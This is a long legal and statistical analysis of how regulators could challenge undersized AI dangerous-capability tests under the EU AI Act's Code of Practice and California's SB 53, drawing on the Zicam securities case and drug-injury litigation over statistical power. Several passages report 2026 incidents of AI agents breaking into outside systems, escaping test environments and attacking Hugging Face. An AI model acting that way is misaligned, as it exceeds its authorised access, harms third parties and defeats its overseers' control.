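In the European Union, a regulator can require a developer to explain how it tested a model, and can fine the developer if the testing fell short of the law. Article 55 of the AI Act covers the most advanced general-purpose models, those that could cause harm on a very large scale. The Act calls this systemic risk. Developers of these models must assess and reduce that risk, and must evaluate the models with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". The article does not mention sample size. Until the EU publishes a technical standard, developers can rely on an approved code of practice to show that they comply.

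Independent experts led by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues drafted the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, published in July 2025. In its Safety and Security chapter, signatories promise to evaluate their models with "high scientific and technical rigour" before release. The Code divides rigour into internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Internal validity means that results are as accurate as scientifically possible within the test, and "free from methodological shortcomings that could undermine the results". According to the glossary, developers may show this by, for example, using large enough samples and measuring statistical significance and statistical power.

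Because this definition includes the word "could", a shortcoming counts if it was capable of undermining the result, whether or not the result was wrong. A regulator applying the Code could therefore conclude that a test was deficient without first finding the dangerous capability.

### One way to show rigour among several

The Code does not require a power analysis. A signatory must achieve internal validity but has some choice about how to demonstrate it. The Code's glossary says that "including" introduces a minimum, but the list that names statistical power instead begins with "may be shown by, e.g." and ends with "and/or". The other items in the list include controlling for confounding variables, inspecting the records of individual runs in detail, and repeating an evaluation under different conditions.

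Developers have less choice in how to demonstrate validity than the list suggests. The glossary says that the right way depends on the risk and the method, and the Code is meant to be interpreted in light of its purpose of assessing and reducing systemic risk. When a developer's evidence is that a model failed every attempt at a task, the obvious doubt is whether it made enough attempts. Disclosing the software settings, which is also on the list, would not address that doubt, but a close reading of the failed runs might, if it showed that the model never got past the first step.

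"Measuring" statistical power is also an odd phrase, because power depends on the success rate the developer chooses. The Code specifies neither a success rate nor a minimum level of power, although regulators in some older fields set such figures. A developer that made 20 attempts could truthfully report almost 100% power by choosing a success rate of 50%.

The Code's preamble says that scrutiny should be proportionate to the risk, so "as accurate as scientifically possible" should not be read literally. No test could meet the literal standard, because one more attempt always adds some accuracy. But proportionality does little to justify a small test of biological weapons ability, because the possible harm is among the worst the Code covers. A developer also cannot argue that the risk was low enough to justify a small test if its only evidence of low risk is that test.

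A developer also could not answer a complaint that 20 attempts were too few simply by showing that its competitors made 20, because signatories promise evaluations that are "at least state-of-the-art". Samwald and colleagues define the state of the art as the forefront of research, which goes beyond best practice, defined as what developers of these models accept as best. The preamble allows less advanced methods if they can conclusively rule out the risk, but a test that leaves a substantial success rate plausible cannot do that on its own.

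### Signatories and everyone else

The Code is voluntary. In *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the European Commission lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the signatories, but not Meta. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, which is the relevant one here.

Breaking the Code is not in itself an offence under the Act, and following it is not conclusive proof of compliance. If a signatory's tests lacked internal validity, the Commission could say that the developer had not shown compliance through the Code. The developer could still argue that its testing met Article 55 in another way. The Commission could fine the developer for the testing itself only if it found that the developer had infringed the Act.

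A developer that has not signed the Code must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission then assesses. The Commission could cite the Code as evidence of what good evaluation involves, but it could not hold the developer to a promise of internal validity that the developer never made. The developer would also have no agreed list of acceptable methods. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, reports that under Commission guidelines, non-signatories should expect more requests for information and should provide more detail.

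A signature on the Code is useful to an enforcer mainly because the signatory can then hardly dispute that sample size is relevant, though it can still dispute whether 20 attempts were enough.

### Duties that help prove a test was too small

Other parts of the Code are firmer than the glossary's list, and some would help an enforcer more.

Signatories promise state-of-the-art elicitation that minimises the risk of underestimating a model. The Code suggests adapting test-time computation, meaning the computing power a model uses while working on a task. Repeated attempts are one way to use it, although the Code does not say so. Signatories must also at least match the elicitation abilities of the people who might misuse the model. A developer whose own account of the threat includes someone who can try 100 times will struggle to justify testing the model with only 20 attempts.

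The Code also makes it harder to blame a small sample on a lack of resources. Evaluation teams must have enough computing power for long runs, parallel runs and re-runs. Under the Code's glossary, these are a minimum because the Code introduces them with "including". Samwald and colleagues also consider at least 20 business days appropriate for most evaluations. It is a little strange that signatories firmly promise the means to repeat a test but make no equally firm promise about how often they will repeat it. Human trials are different because the Code calls for adequate staffing but does not mention recruiting hundreds of participants.

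Sampling error also matters when a developer claims that a new model is no more dangerous than an earlier one. Under the Code, a "similarly safe or safer" model does not need independent external evaluation or some of the usual reporting. To qualify, the model must score no higher than the earlier one on relevant benchmarks, within a negligible margin of error, and the developer must add a safety margin wide enough to cover measurement errors. If both models answer 20 of 50 questions correctly, the 95% confidence interval for the difference between them is about 19 percentage points either way, treating their results as independent. With 2,000 questions and the same percentage correct, it is about 3 points either way. A short benchmark makes it harder to tell two models apart, but it also requires a wider safety margin, so the developer should gain nothing from keeping it short.

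When a signatory decides whether a model's risks are acceptable, it must leave a similar margin for uncertainty in the assessment, such as weak elicitation or the poor record of similar assessments. Most published thresholds don't state what test result would place a model above them. The Code's requirement for measurable risk tiers may be the AI Office's best way to get that number, because a developer with a measurable tier should be able to say what result would have placed the model in it. The Office can then calculate how often the test would have missed that result.

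Before release, signatories send the Office a report with all the relevant evaluation results and an explanation of how they ran and scored each test and elicited the model's capabilities. The Code's list of what to report does not mention the number of attempts, but it covers any information needed to understand the results, and a result of zero successes can't be interpreted without knowing the number of attempts. The report must also contain at least five randomly chosen samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and the Office can ask for more. This minimum applies only to the samples in the report, not to the number of attempts a test needs.

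Signatories must also keep detailed descriptions of their evaluations for at least ten years after release, and track the key decisions in their risk assessments. A developer that chose 20 attempts for a reason should have a record of that reason. If it has none, the Office has some evidence that nobody considered whether 20 was enough.

### What the AI Office can do

The European Commission's AI Office, which enforces these rules, gained its powers on 2 August 2026, a year after the duties took effect. Enforcement starts another year later for models that were already on the market when the duties began, according to *European Commission receives final version of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a notice from Malta's data protection authority (IDPC).

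Under Article 91, the Commission can request a developer's documentation and any other information it needs to judge compliance. If the answers are insufficient, Article 92 allows the Office to evaluate the model, either itself or through independent experts. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the details. Access can extend to everything the developer's employees have, including the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour). The Commission can also set a minimum speed for the access, which would make it practical to repeat a 20-attempt test several hundred times.

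The Commission can then require a developer to comply, reduce a risk or, in extreme cases, withdraw the model. Christoph notes that the Commission can instead accept a developer's commitments and make them binding, much as it does in competition cases.

Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission must find that the developer acted "intentionally or negligently", and must take into account the gravity and duration of the infringement and any commitments the developer made under a code of practice. The developer has at least 21 days to answer the Commission's preliminary findings, in no more than 50 pages plus annexes. The Court of Justice of the European Union can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

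The Commission normally has five years from the infringement to impose a fine. A request for information restarts this period, up to a usual limit of ten years. The Code's record-keeping period is therefore long enough to cover most cases.

### Enforcement so far

The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes technical compliance dialogues as "a first tool of choice" for the AI Office, with formal powers available if dialogue is not enough. Before those powers applied, larger developers had been hesitant to share information, according to an official quoted by Bertuzzi (2026) in *EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance*.

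The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Developers of models with systemic risk also received questions about Article 55. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) reports that the Commission left out some developers because it had already been in close dialogue with them.

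In September, after AI agents had broken into outside organisations' systems, a Commission spokesperson said the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models (Cornelißen, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026). In October, Euronews asked whether the Act covers models that escape from a test environment (*EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026). Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) relays that the Office judged the documents OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered insufficient, then sent both companies requests covering security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how people use the models.

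As of early December 2026, the Office appears to have made requests like these but imposed no fine and opened no formal proceeding. Nobody has reported a complaint about the size of a test. A case about an undersized test of a released model would at least avoid the dispute over escaped agents, because the Code plainly covers evaluations before release.

Staffing may limit what the Office can take on. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reports that the Office's evaluation unit has 36 people. The Office can also draw on a panel of 60 independent experts and a scientific adviser on model testing, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Checking whether a reported sample could support a stated conclusion takes little work compared with testing a model, so a small office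 has reason to start there.

### Twenty failures and no power analysis

Suppose a signatory reports that its new model failed all 20 attempts at a task that stands in for part of a biological attack, and concludes that the model is below its capability threshold. The report contains no power analysis, and nobody has since found the capability in the model.

The Office would probably first ask why the developer chose 20, what success rate would have put the model in the higher risk tier, and what else the conclusion was based on. The strength of the Office's case would depend largely on the answers.

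The Office's best allegation would be that the test could not support the conclusion, because 20 failures in 20 attempts leave a success rate of up to 14% plausible. Such a small sample "could undermine the results", so the evaluation lacked internal validity. The Office could add that the developer ignored the state of the art, since the rule of three has been in print since 1983 and both 2026 studies show how to plan such a test. If the developer had not widened its safety margin to account for the uncertainty, that would be a separate failure.

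The missing power analysis is a weaker complaint by itself. The developer would reply that the Code offers power only as an example, and that other evidence showed the test was valid. The developer might have read every transcript and found that the model never came close to succeeding, or used an expert team that had drawn out the same ability from a model known to have it. Kaur's calculations support the argument from the expert team, provided the developer had measured the team's success rate. With that evidence, 20 attempts could be ample. The Code lists examples partly to allow for such cases.

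The developer might also say that the 20 attempts were only a small part of its assessment. The Office would have little reason to single out one small test if a large uplift trial and several broader sets of tasks supported the same conclusion. But if the other evidence came from more tests with 20 attempts at closely related tasks, they might all miss the same capabilities.

The developer could also reply that the test was a quick check. The Code lets signatories run "lighter-touch" evaluations during development without meeting its standard of rigour, but this exemption doesn't cover evaluations in the full assessment it requires before release. The developer could therefore use this defence only if it had not relied on the 20 attempts to justify releasing the model.

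The developer's strongest reply would be that its threshold meant a success rate high enough for 20 attempts to detect. If it had written that rate down before the test, the dispute would be about whether the threshold was reasonable. Otherwise, the Office could ask how a tier with no stated rate was measurable. In both cases the developer would have to defend a specific success rate, which it has usually been able to avoid doing in public.

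Even after a clear breach of the Code, the Commission could not impose a fine without showing that the developer infringed Article 55 and was at least negligent. It could argue that a company should have known to check statistical power if it had signed a document naming sample size and power, and had staff who could do the calculation in minutes. The developer would point out that the Code sets no minimum. Its defence would be stronger if the Office had seen similar tests in earlier compliance dialogues and raised no objection. A warning in one of those dialogues would weaken that defence, because the developer could hardly call a repeated mistake innocent.

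The developer could also run several hundred more attempts during the case. If all of them failed, that would be good evidence that the model is safe and would make the infringement look less serious. It would not fix the original assessment, which the Code requires signatories to complete before release. If any attempt succeeded, the Office would have evidence beyond the sample size to support its case.

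A binding commitment to run larger tests in future seems a more likely outcome than a fine. The expense would be modest for computer-based tasks. Such a commitment would spare the developer from admitting that its earlier test was deficient and the Office from proving it in court.

Article 101 also allows fines for supplying incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in reply to a formal request. If the developer told the Office that 20 failures had "ruled out" the ability and gave no other evidence, the Commission could challenge that statement without first deciding how many attempts the Code requires.

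## California's ban on misleading safety statements and the Zicam precedent

California regulates what developers tell the public about their tests but mostly leaves the quality of the tests to them. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to companies that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations, and most of its duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million.

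These large developers must publish and follow a framework describing how they define and assess capability thresholds. When they release a new model, they must also publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments and of the results, and a system card satisfies this requirement. The Act sets no minimum number of attempts, tasks or participants. It encourages, but does not require, disclosures that match industry best practice.

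California bars developers from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models or about how they manage it. It also bars large developers from making such statements about whether they follow their framework. Neither ban applies to a statement that was "made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances". A large developer that breaks these rules faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, and only the state's Attorney General can sue for it.

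The Act limits catastrophic risk to cases where a model could contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. A claim that a model is below a biological weapons threshold clearly concerns such a risk, but a claim that it cannot replace a junior researcher, like the one Anthropic based on its staff survey, may not. Even then, if a developer's framework includes a threshold for automated research, a misleading statement about how the developer assessed it could break the ban on misleading statements about the framework.

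### Promises in a developer's own framework

The size of a test could matter under SB 53 if the developer had promised a larger one. Suppose a developer's framework promises tests large enough to rule out a 1% success rate with 95% confidence, but the developer clears a model after it fails all 20 attempts at a task. The developer has broken its promise, because ruling out that rate takes at least 299 attempts. The Attorney General would not have to show that the model was dangerous or that anyone was misled. The good-faith defence would not help the developer, because its wording covers only statements.

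Few developers have promised anything so precise. If a developer promises only "rigorous" testing, it can argue that the word has no fixed meaning. The Attorney General may find firmer commitments in the part of the framework where the Act requires developers to describe how they incorporate national and international standards and industry best practices. A developer that promises to follow the STREAM reporting standard, for example, has promised to say what its uplift trials have the statistical power to show. A developer that repeats the EU Code's commitment to internal validity could face a claim in California for breaking that commitment.

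Enforcing promises in this way gives developers a reason to make vague ones. A company that promises 299 attempts and makes 200 has broken its framework, but it could have made only 20 without breaking it if the framework had given no number. Developers also have 30 days to publish a material change to their frameworks and the reason for it, so a developer could arguably cut the required number of attempts, test a model and release it before the public learned of the change.

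### When "ruled out" is misleading

Test size could also matter because of what the developer says about the result. If the model failed all 20 attempts, the developer can truthfully say so. But "Our tests rule out that the model has crossed the threshold" is also a claim about what those attempts can show, and 20 failures leave a success rate of up to 14% plausible. A reader would take this claim to mean that the tests would probably have caught a dangerous model. If they would not have, the claim is misleading even if the model is safe. Advertising law already treats claims about what tests prove in much the same way.

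A flat statement that the model is below the threshold is harder to challenge because it may well be true. The Attorney General would have to argue that the statement implies adequate testing, and that is easier to show if the developer cites the test as its reason.

Developers often write that they "believe" a model is below a threshold. In *Omnicare* (2015), a case about a share offering, the US Supreme Court held that even an honest opinion can mislead if the speaker omits important facts about its basis. The Court's example was a company that says it believes its conduct is lawful without having consulted a lawyer. A developer that gives its opinion of a model's safety without disclosing that the opinion rests on 20 attempts is open to a similar objection.

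Publishing the number of attempts makes a misleading-statement claim harder to win, because a specialist can quickly calculate that a success rate of up to 14% remains plausible. Most of the public can't, so the number alone may not correct a confident "ruled out" in the same paragraph. A developer that also states the 14% figure and explains what it means faces little risk from such a claim.

### Two trials and a lost sense of smell

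SB 53 does not define "materially". The closest precedent is a securities case, *Matrixx Initiatives v. Siracusano* (2011), in which a company answered reports of harm by citing trials that found none.

Matrixx sold Zicam, a zinc cold remedy that some customers applied inside the nose. Investors who later sued the company alleged that it knew of at least 12 people who had lost their sense of smell after using Zicam, according to Bloomberg Law's *Trapped in the Matrixx* (2011). When Matrixx learned in 2003 that two researchers planned to present such cases at a medical meeting, it told them they could not use its name or its products' names, according to SupplySide Supplement Journal's *The Supreme Court's Matrixx Initiatives Decision*. The company then said it expected revenue to grow by 50%. In November it warned investors about the risk of product liability claims, but did not mention that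 customers had already brought two.

As news of the lawsuits and a government inquiry spread, Matrixx issued press releases saying that two randomised trials had "well established" the safety and efficacy of zinc gluconate, Zicam's active ingredient. The company said that neither trial had any reports of lost smell and that the rate of side effects did not differ significantly between the treated and placebo groups.

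The trials were probably the two published ones that found a benefit from zinc gluconate nasal gel, one in 2000 with 213 participants and one in 2003 with 80. About 150 of these people received zinc. If none of them lost their sense of smell, the 95% upper bound on the risk is about 2%, or one user in 50. If the true risk were one in 1,000, a group this size would have no cases 86% of the time. People with colds often lose some of their sense of smell anyway, so a short trial could also miss a lasting loss. The trials were therefore weak evidence that the over-the-counter gel did not cause a rare injury, although they may have been large enough to show whether it shortened colds.

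Investors sued for securities fraud. Matrixx argued that reports of side effects could not be material, meaning important enough to require disclosure, unless they were statistically significant. At oral argument before the Supreme Court (2011), its lawyer said that without reliable evidence of a causal link, neither the company nor an investor would have reason to think a report indicated a problem with the product.

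The Court unanimously disagreed. According to Proskauer's *Supreme Court Rejects Bright Lines Materiality Test*, it asked whether a reasonable investor would probably have seen the omitted fact as significantly altering the "total mix" of available information. Pillsbury's *High Court Rejects Statistical Significance as Materiality Test* explains that this judgment includes considering the source, content and context of the reports, and what the company had said in public. An investor might care about a dozen cases because they could lead to lawsuits or action by the drug regulator, whether or not statistical evidence linked them to the product.

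Bloomberg Law gives a further reason to reject Matrixx's rule. Whether a dozen case reports are statistically significant depends on how many cases one would expect without Zicam. That number changes if one compares Zicam users with the whole population, everyone with a cold, or users of other nasal sprays. Under Matrixx's rule, companies and investors would each have hired statisticians to find the comparison that suited them. A developer has the same freedom if it sees its test's result before choosing the success rate the test had to detect.

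### What the Zicam case leaves open

Matrixx had used the lack of statistical significance both to reassure the public and to dismiss the reports. The Court rejected only the second use, and did not decide whether the two trials were too small to support the press releases. It ruled only that the investors' claim could go ahead, not that Matrixx had committed fraud or that Zicam had harmed anyone. Courts treat disputes about causation differently.

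The more important limit is that Matrixx had reports of actual injuries. A developer whose model has failed 20 attempts has no evidence of danger and omits only the weakness of its own test. That omission could still alter the total mix of information, because readers would trust the result less if they knew the test would often have missed a dangerous model. But this argument extends the reasoning in *Matrixx* to a situation the Court never considered.

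The precedent fits better if a developer has warning signs as well as a null result, such as an outside tester who got further with the model or staff who said it could already do the job. A developer that left out such signs because they were few or not statistically significant would be making Matrixx's argument. Anthropic's survey is a weaker comparison because the company disclosed the worrying first answers and explained why it discounted them.

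The investors also did not have to wait for proof that Zicam was dangerous. Their lawsuit concerned what the company knew and said in 2003 and 2004. In 2009 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) concluded from more than 130 reports that the products might pose a serious risk.

### What a developer must have known

SB 53 is easier to enforce than securities fraud law, which requires proof that a company intended to deceive or was at least reckless. According to Akin Gump's *Supreme Court Gives Guidance on Materiality Standard Under Federal Securities Laws*, the court of appeals in the Zicam case inferred intent or recklessness because withholding the reports was "an extreme departure from the standards of ordinary care". The Supreme Court upheld its decision. Under SB 53, a developer loses its defence if it was dishonest or if its statement was unreasonable, so the Attorney General doesn't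 have to prove that the developer knew its test was too small.

A developer that did know would have almost no defence. Evidence of this knowledge might be an internal calculation of the 14%, or an email rejecting a plan for 300 attempts because a success would delay the release. It would most likely come from an employee who worked on the assessment. SB 53 protects employees responsible for assessing the most serious risks when they have reasonable cause to believe they are reporting a violation, and lets them report directly to the Attorney General.

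The more common case is probably that nobody did the calculation. The developer could say it relied on experienced staff and tested as much as its competitors did. That argument is stronger here than under the EU Code, because SB 53 does not require state-of-the-art evaluation. But the developer would still have to explain why nobody checked a claim about mass casualties before publishing it.

Human trials are expensive, so a developer has a better excuse for running a small one than for running too few attempts on a computer. But the cost doesn't excuse the developer for saying that the small trial had ruled something out.

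The defence would be strongest for a developer that had stated in advance the success rate its test needed to detect. Critics might prefer a lower rate, but a statement can be reasonable even if some experts disagree with it.

A developer's knowledge can also change after publication. Anthropic's miscount of one survey answer was probably too small to be material, but repeating the original sentence after METR had pointed out the error would be harder to defend. Similarly, a critic who sends a developer the arithmetic on its 20 attempts makes it harder to repeat the claim in the next system card.

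### Who checks, and who has been sued

The maximum penalty for one violation is modest for companies of this size, at 0.2% of the revenue threshold for a "large" developer. It is far more than the cost of several hundred extra runs on a computer, so it could deter a developer from skimping on them. It would do less to encourage large human trials, because paying participants $20 an hour for the 870-person laboratory trial described earlier would cost about $2.7 million.

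Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the Act has no systematic way to verify compliance, which leaves enforcement to depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. This is fair, since the Act doesn't require any agency to repeat or audit a developer's tests. The lack of verification matters less for small sample sizes than for most flaws, because anyone can check whether 20 failures support a claim once the developer has published the sample size. But the Act requires only summaries, which might leave out the sample size, and it lets developers redact trade secrets and information that could threaten security.

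*Trust but Verify*, a November 2026 report by Singer, Bateman, Ziosi and colleagues for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, is more hopeful. It argues that SB 53 relies on companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence for them, and enables government to verify their claims. It adds that California will need to strengthen its "evaluation and assessment ecosystem". The two views overlap, since developers' disclosures are of little use for verification unless somebody has the skills and information to check them.

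Attorney General Rob Bonta has already sued OpenAI over its safety claims. He filed the case in San Francisco on 16 November 2026, as Barmann (2026) reports in *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2026) says OpenAI assured the public that it ran its experiments under strict control and constant oversight. But in July, hundreds of agents running on its experimental models attacked the AI hosting platform Hugging Face for about two and a half days. The front page of the complaint cites California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not SB 53.

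That case concerns security and monitoring and involves a victim, so it is unlikely to settle whether a small test can make a statement misleading when no harm has followed. A coalition of advocacy groups had sued five AI companies four days earlier to halt further development, according to LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026), but private groups cannot sue for SB 53's penalties. As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have brought a case under SB 53 about the size of a capability test.

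The July attack led to calls to amend the Act. It fell outside the Act's disclosure and enforcement rules, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*. One reason is that losing control of a model counts as a reportable incident only if it causes death or injury. Scott Wiener, the senator who wrote SB 53, called the gap a mistake, as Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. OpenAI has asked the state to extend the law to models still in training or evaluation and to require developers to monitor them for serious incidents. Neither change would specify how many times developers must test a model.

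### New York, Illinois and Congress

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version the legislature first passed in June 2025 required developers to record their tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them, which would have to include the number of attempts. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after agreeing on changes that brought it closer to SB 53. The state's Attorney General can sue over false statements, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones.

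Illinois lawmakers had passed their own bill by June 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026). The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares the three states' laws and describes all of them as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. It prefers this approach to detailed rules because the technology changes faster than such rules can. The same reasoning would count against setting a minimum sample size in state law, but not against requiring developers to publish the sample size they used.

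Congress could displace much of this, because SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill, would create a single national standard for transparency, auditing and reporting of catastrophic risk, according to its sponsors' announcement on Capitol Releases. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows that the bill went to House committees on 23 July and was still pending there in September. The bill includes independent audits, so an auditor with enough access could ask why a developer stopped at 20 attempts.

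A Senate draft would go further, overriding state AI laws, imposing a duty of care on AI companies and letting the federal government block unsafe models, as Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. Depending on its wording, a duty of care could make careless testing a violation even if the developer had promised nothing about its tests and described the results accurately.

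## Studies called too small in drug-injury and discrimination trials

People argued in court about the statistical power of studies long before anyone tested AI models for dangerous capabilities. These arguments usually arise when people sue a drug company because they believe its drug injured them. The company says its trials found no statistically significant risk, and the patients' expert replies that the trials were underpowered, meaning too small to have a good chance of finding one. In American federal courts, a judge first decides whether a jury may hear the expert. The judge is supposed to check that the expert's methods are reliable and leave the jury to decide whether the conclusions are right.

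### The Avandia litigation

Avandia is a diabetes drug made by GlaxoSmithKline (GSK). Patients who believed it had caused their heart attacks sued, and the federal courts assigned the cases to one judge in Philadelphia, Cynthia Rufe. GSK asked her to exclude three of the patients' experts, arguing that no randomised trial had found a significant rise in heart attacks. Rufe (2011) agreed in *In re Avandia* that no randomised trial had found such a rise.

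GSK relied mostly on three trials of Avandia. It had designed one, RECORD, to study heart safety, and that trial found no significant increase in heart attacks, hospital stays for heart disease or deaths. The other two, ADOPT and DREAM, tested how well the drug controlled blood sugar. In both, patients on Avandia had more heart problems, but the differences were not statistically significant.

The experts called all of these trials underpowered for heart risks. Many patients dropped out of RECORD, and many took statins, which prevent heart attacks, so there were fewer heart attacks than expected. Statin use also rose 9% more in the Avandia group than in the comparison group, which could have hidden some harm. A larger trial would have made up for the shortage of heart attacks but not for the uneven use of statins.

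Researchers had tried to get more power by pooling trials. The best-known analysis, by Nissen, combined 42 trials and found a 43% increase in heart attacks with Avandia (p = 0.031). GSK and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) found similar results in their own analyses. But another pooled analysis found no increase, and of 23 published observational studies, nine found a significant increase, thirteen found no significant difference and one found that the drug protected patients.

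GSK objected that pooled analyses are better for suggesting hypotheses than for testing them. Rufe replied that once such an analysis suggests a serious danger, running a trial large enough to confirm the danger may be unethical. The FDA had asked GSK for a trial comparing Avandia with a rival drug, then suspended that trial over safety concerns.

Rufe admitted all three experts because she found that they had used nonsignificant results only to support conclusions they drew from significant ones. She did not rely on the trials' low power, and her reasoning would not have covered an expert who had only underpowered trials. Schachtman Law's *The Other Shoe Drops for GSK in Avandia MDL* (2011) reports that ten days later she also let experts testify about the cause of one patient's injury, in the first case set for trial.

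Her opinion is less reliable on the statistics. She accepts that trials of diabetics need many participants because diabetics already have a high risk of heart attack. That is true for detecting a fixed number of extra heart attacks per 100 patients, but a high background risk reduces the number of participants needed to detect a fixed percentage increase, such as 43%, because there are more heart attacks to count. She also misreads DREAM's p-value of 0.08 as a 92% likelihood that the difference was not due to chance. It means that if Avandia had no effect, chance would produce a difference at least that large 8% of the time.

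One of the three experts, the statistician Nicholas Jewell, was excluded from a later case about the antidepressant Zoloft. An appeals court upheld the exclusion because he had not explained why he departed from standard techniques, according to Troutman's *A Victory for Reliable Scientific Opinion in the Third Circuit*. In 2013 the FDA eased its restrictions on Avandia after a re-examination of RECORD found no higher risk of heart attack than with standard diabetes drugs. The experts' complaint about power had meant only that the trials could not show Avandia was safe, so the drug could still have been safe.

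### Hormone therapy and a morning sickness drug

A year after the Avandia ruling, an appeals court considered testimony from an expert who discounted a trial of 16,608 women. Pamela Kuhn and Shirley Davidson had developed breast cancer after taking Prempro, a hormone therapy made by Wyeth. Kuhn had taken it for just over three years and Davidson for less than two. The trial, part of the Women's Health Initiative, had shown that Prempro raises the risk of breast cancer. But in the first two years women on Prempro had less breast cancer than women on a placebo, and in the third year the rates were similar.

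The women's expert, Donald Austin, said the trial lacked the power to detect a risk from short-term use. A magistrate judge excluded his testimony. Austin had written his report in about five hours. The order, *Kuhn v. Wyeth, Inc., et al* (U.S. District Court for the Western District of Arkansas, 2011), cites his earlier agreement that no other randomised trial of hormone therapy had greater power.

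Wollman (2012), in *Pamela Kuhn v. Wyeth, Inc.*, reversed that decision for a 2–1 majority of the Eighth Circuit. The majority held that the women had to show only that Austin had reached his contrary opinion by a sound method, not that the clinical trial's finding about short use was wrong. It found that three large observational studies gave him enough support. One of these, of 67,754 American women, found a significant increase in risk after two to three years of use. Judge Loken dissented, mainly because he thought the majority should have deferred to the lower court.

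Much of Austin's criticism was about bias rather than sample size. The women in the trial were more than ten years past the onset of menopause, much older than most women who start hormone therapy. About 40% of participants dropped out, and about 11% of the placebo group began taking hormones. A larger trial of similar women would have had the same problems. Wollman recognised that a study's power differs from its overall reliability, but a footnote in his opinion equates power with "the probability of observing false negatives", when it is the probability of avoiding them.

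An older opinion from the Third Circuit discusses the two kinds of error more carefully than either of these. Amy DeLuca was born with limb defects after her mother took Bendectin, a drug for morning sickness. No published study had found a statistically significant link between the drug and such defects. Her family's expert, Alan Done, reanalysed the published data using a method that gave less weight to significance, and the trial judge excluded his testimony.

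In *Amy DeLuca v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals, Inc.*, Stapleton (1990) reversed the lower court's decision. He explained that a 5% significance level limits only the risk of concluding that a harmless drug causes birth defects. The risk of missing a real effect can be much larger, and he cited an estimate from a job discrimination case that put it at 50%. That figure applies only when the true effect is exactly as large as the smallest result that would count as significant. For a given true effect, a larger sample lowers the risk of missing it.

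Merrell Dow wanted a rule barring experts from blaming Bendectin without results significant at the 5% level. Stapleton declined to decide this without more help from the parties and experts. He thought the underlying question was how much risk of each type of error the courts should tolerate.

He also warned that admitting Done's testimony might not be enough. If the family relied on population data alone, and New Jersey applied the usual standard of proof, they would have to show that Bendectin more than doubled the risk. Otherwise, at least half the defects among exposed children would have happened anyway. Merrell Dow won again in the lower court in 1992, and the Third Circuit upheld that result in *DeLuca by DeLuca v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals Inc* (1993).

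### Intervals instead of power

Nathan Schachtman, a lawyer who defends companies in injury suits, thinks Rufe and Wollman let plaintiffs' experts mislead them about power. In Schachtman Law's *Power in the Courts — Part One*, he points out that an expert can make any study look weak by choosing a tiny effect for it to detect, such as a 1% increase in risk.

The RECORD trial, for example, estimated that Avandia multiplied the risk of a heart attack by 1.14, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.80 to 1.63, according to *Improper Claims That Studies Lack Power, Made Without Specifying An Alternative Hypothesis*. The width of that interval is enough to work out roughly how often an equally precise trial would detect true effects of various sizes.

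| True effect on the risk of heart attack | Chance of finding a significant increase |
|---|---|
| 1% increase | 3% |
| 20% increase | 17% |
| 43% increase | 50% |
| Doubling | 97% |

The patients' experts could fairly say that RECORD had an even chance of missing the 43% increase in the Nissen analysis, though Schachtman can fairly reply that it would almost certainly have detected a doubling. Rufe did not say what size of effect the trials were too small to detect, so readers cannot tell whether the criticism was right.

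A trial needs more people to detect a smaller effect. If 3% of patients would have heart attacks without the drug, a trial with 80% power needs about 750 people per group to detect a doubling of that rate and about 3,300 to detect a 43% increase. Schachtman accepts that a doubling can be a reasonable effect size to choose in court, since judges often use it to decide whether a drug caused a particular injury. In *Miller v. Pfizer*, a suit over an antidepressant, the court's own expert calculated that a pooled analysis had a better than 90% chance of detecting a doubling of the risk of suicidal behaviour.

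Many statisticians say that power is irrelevant once a study's results are in. Schachtman Law's *Power in the Courts — Part Two* collects statements of this view from textbooks, journals and reporting standards. Steven Goodman and Jesse Berlin wrote in 1994 that power is exclusively a "pretrial concept", and that readers should interpret results with confidence intervals or similar methods. John Hoenig and Dennis Heisey argued in 2001 that power calculations add nothing once researchers have a confidence interval.

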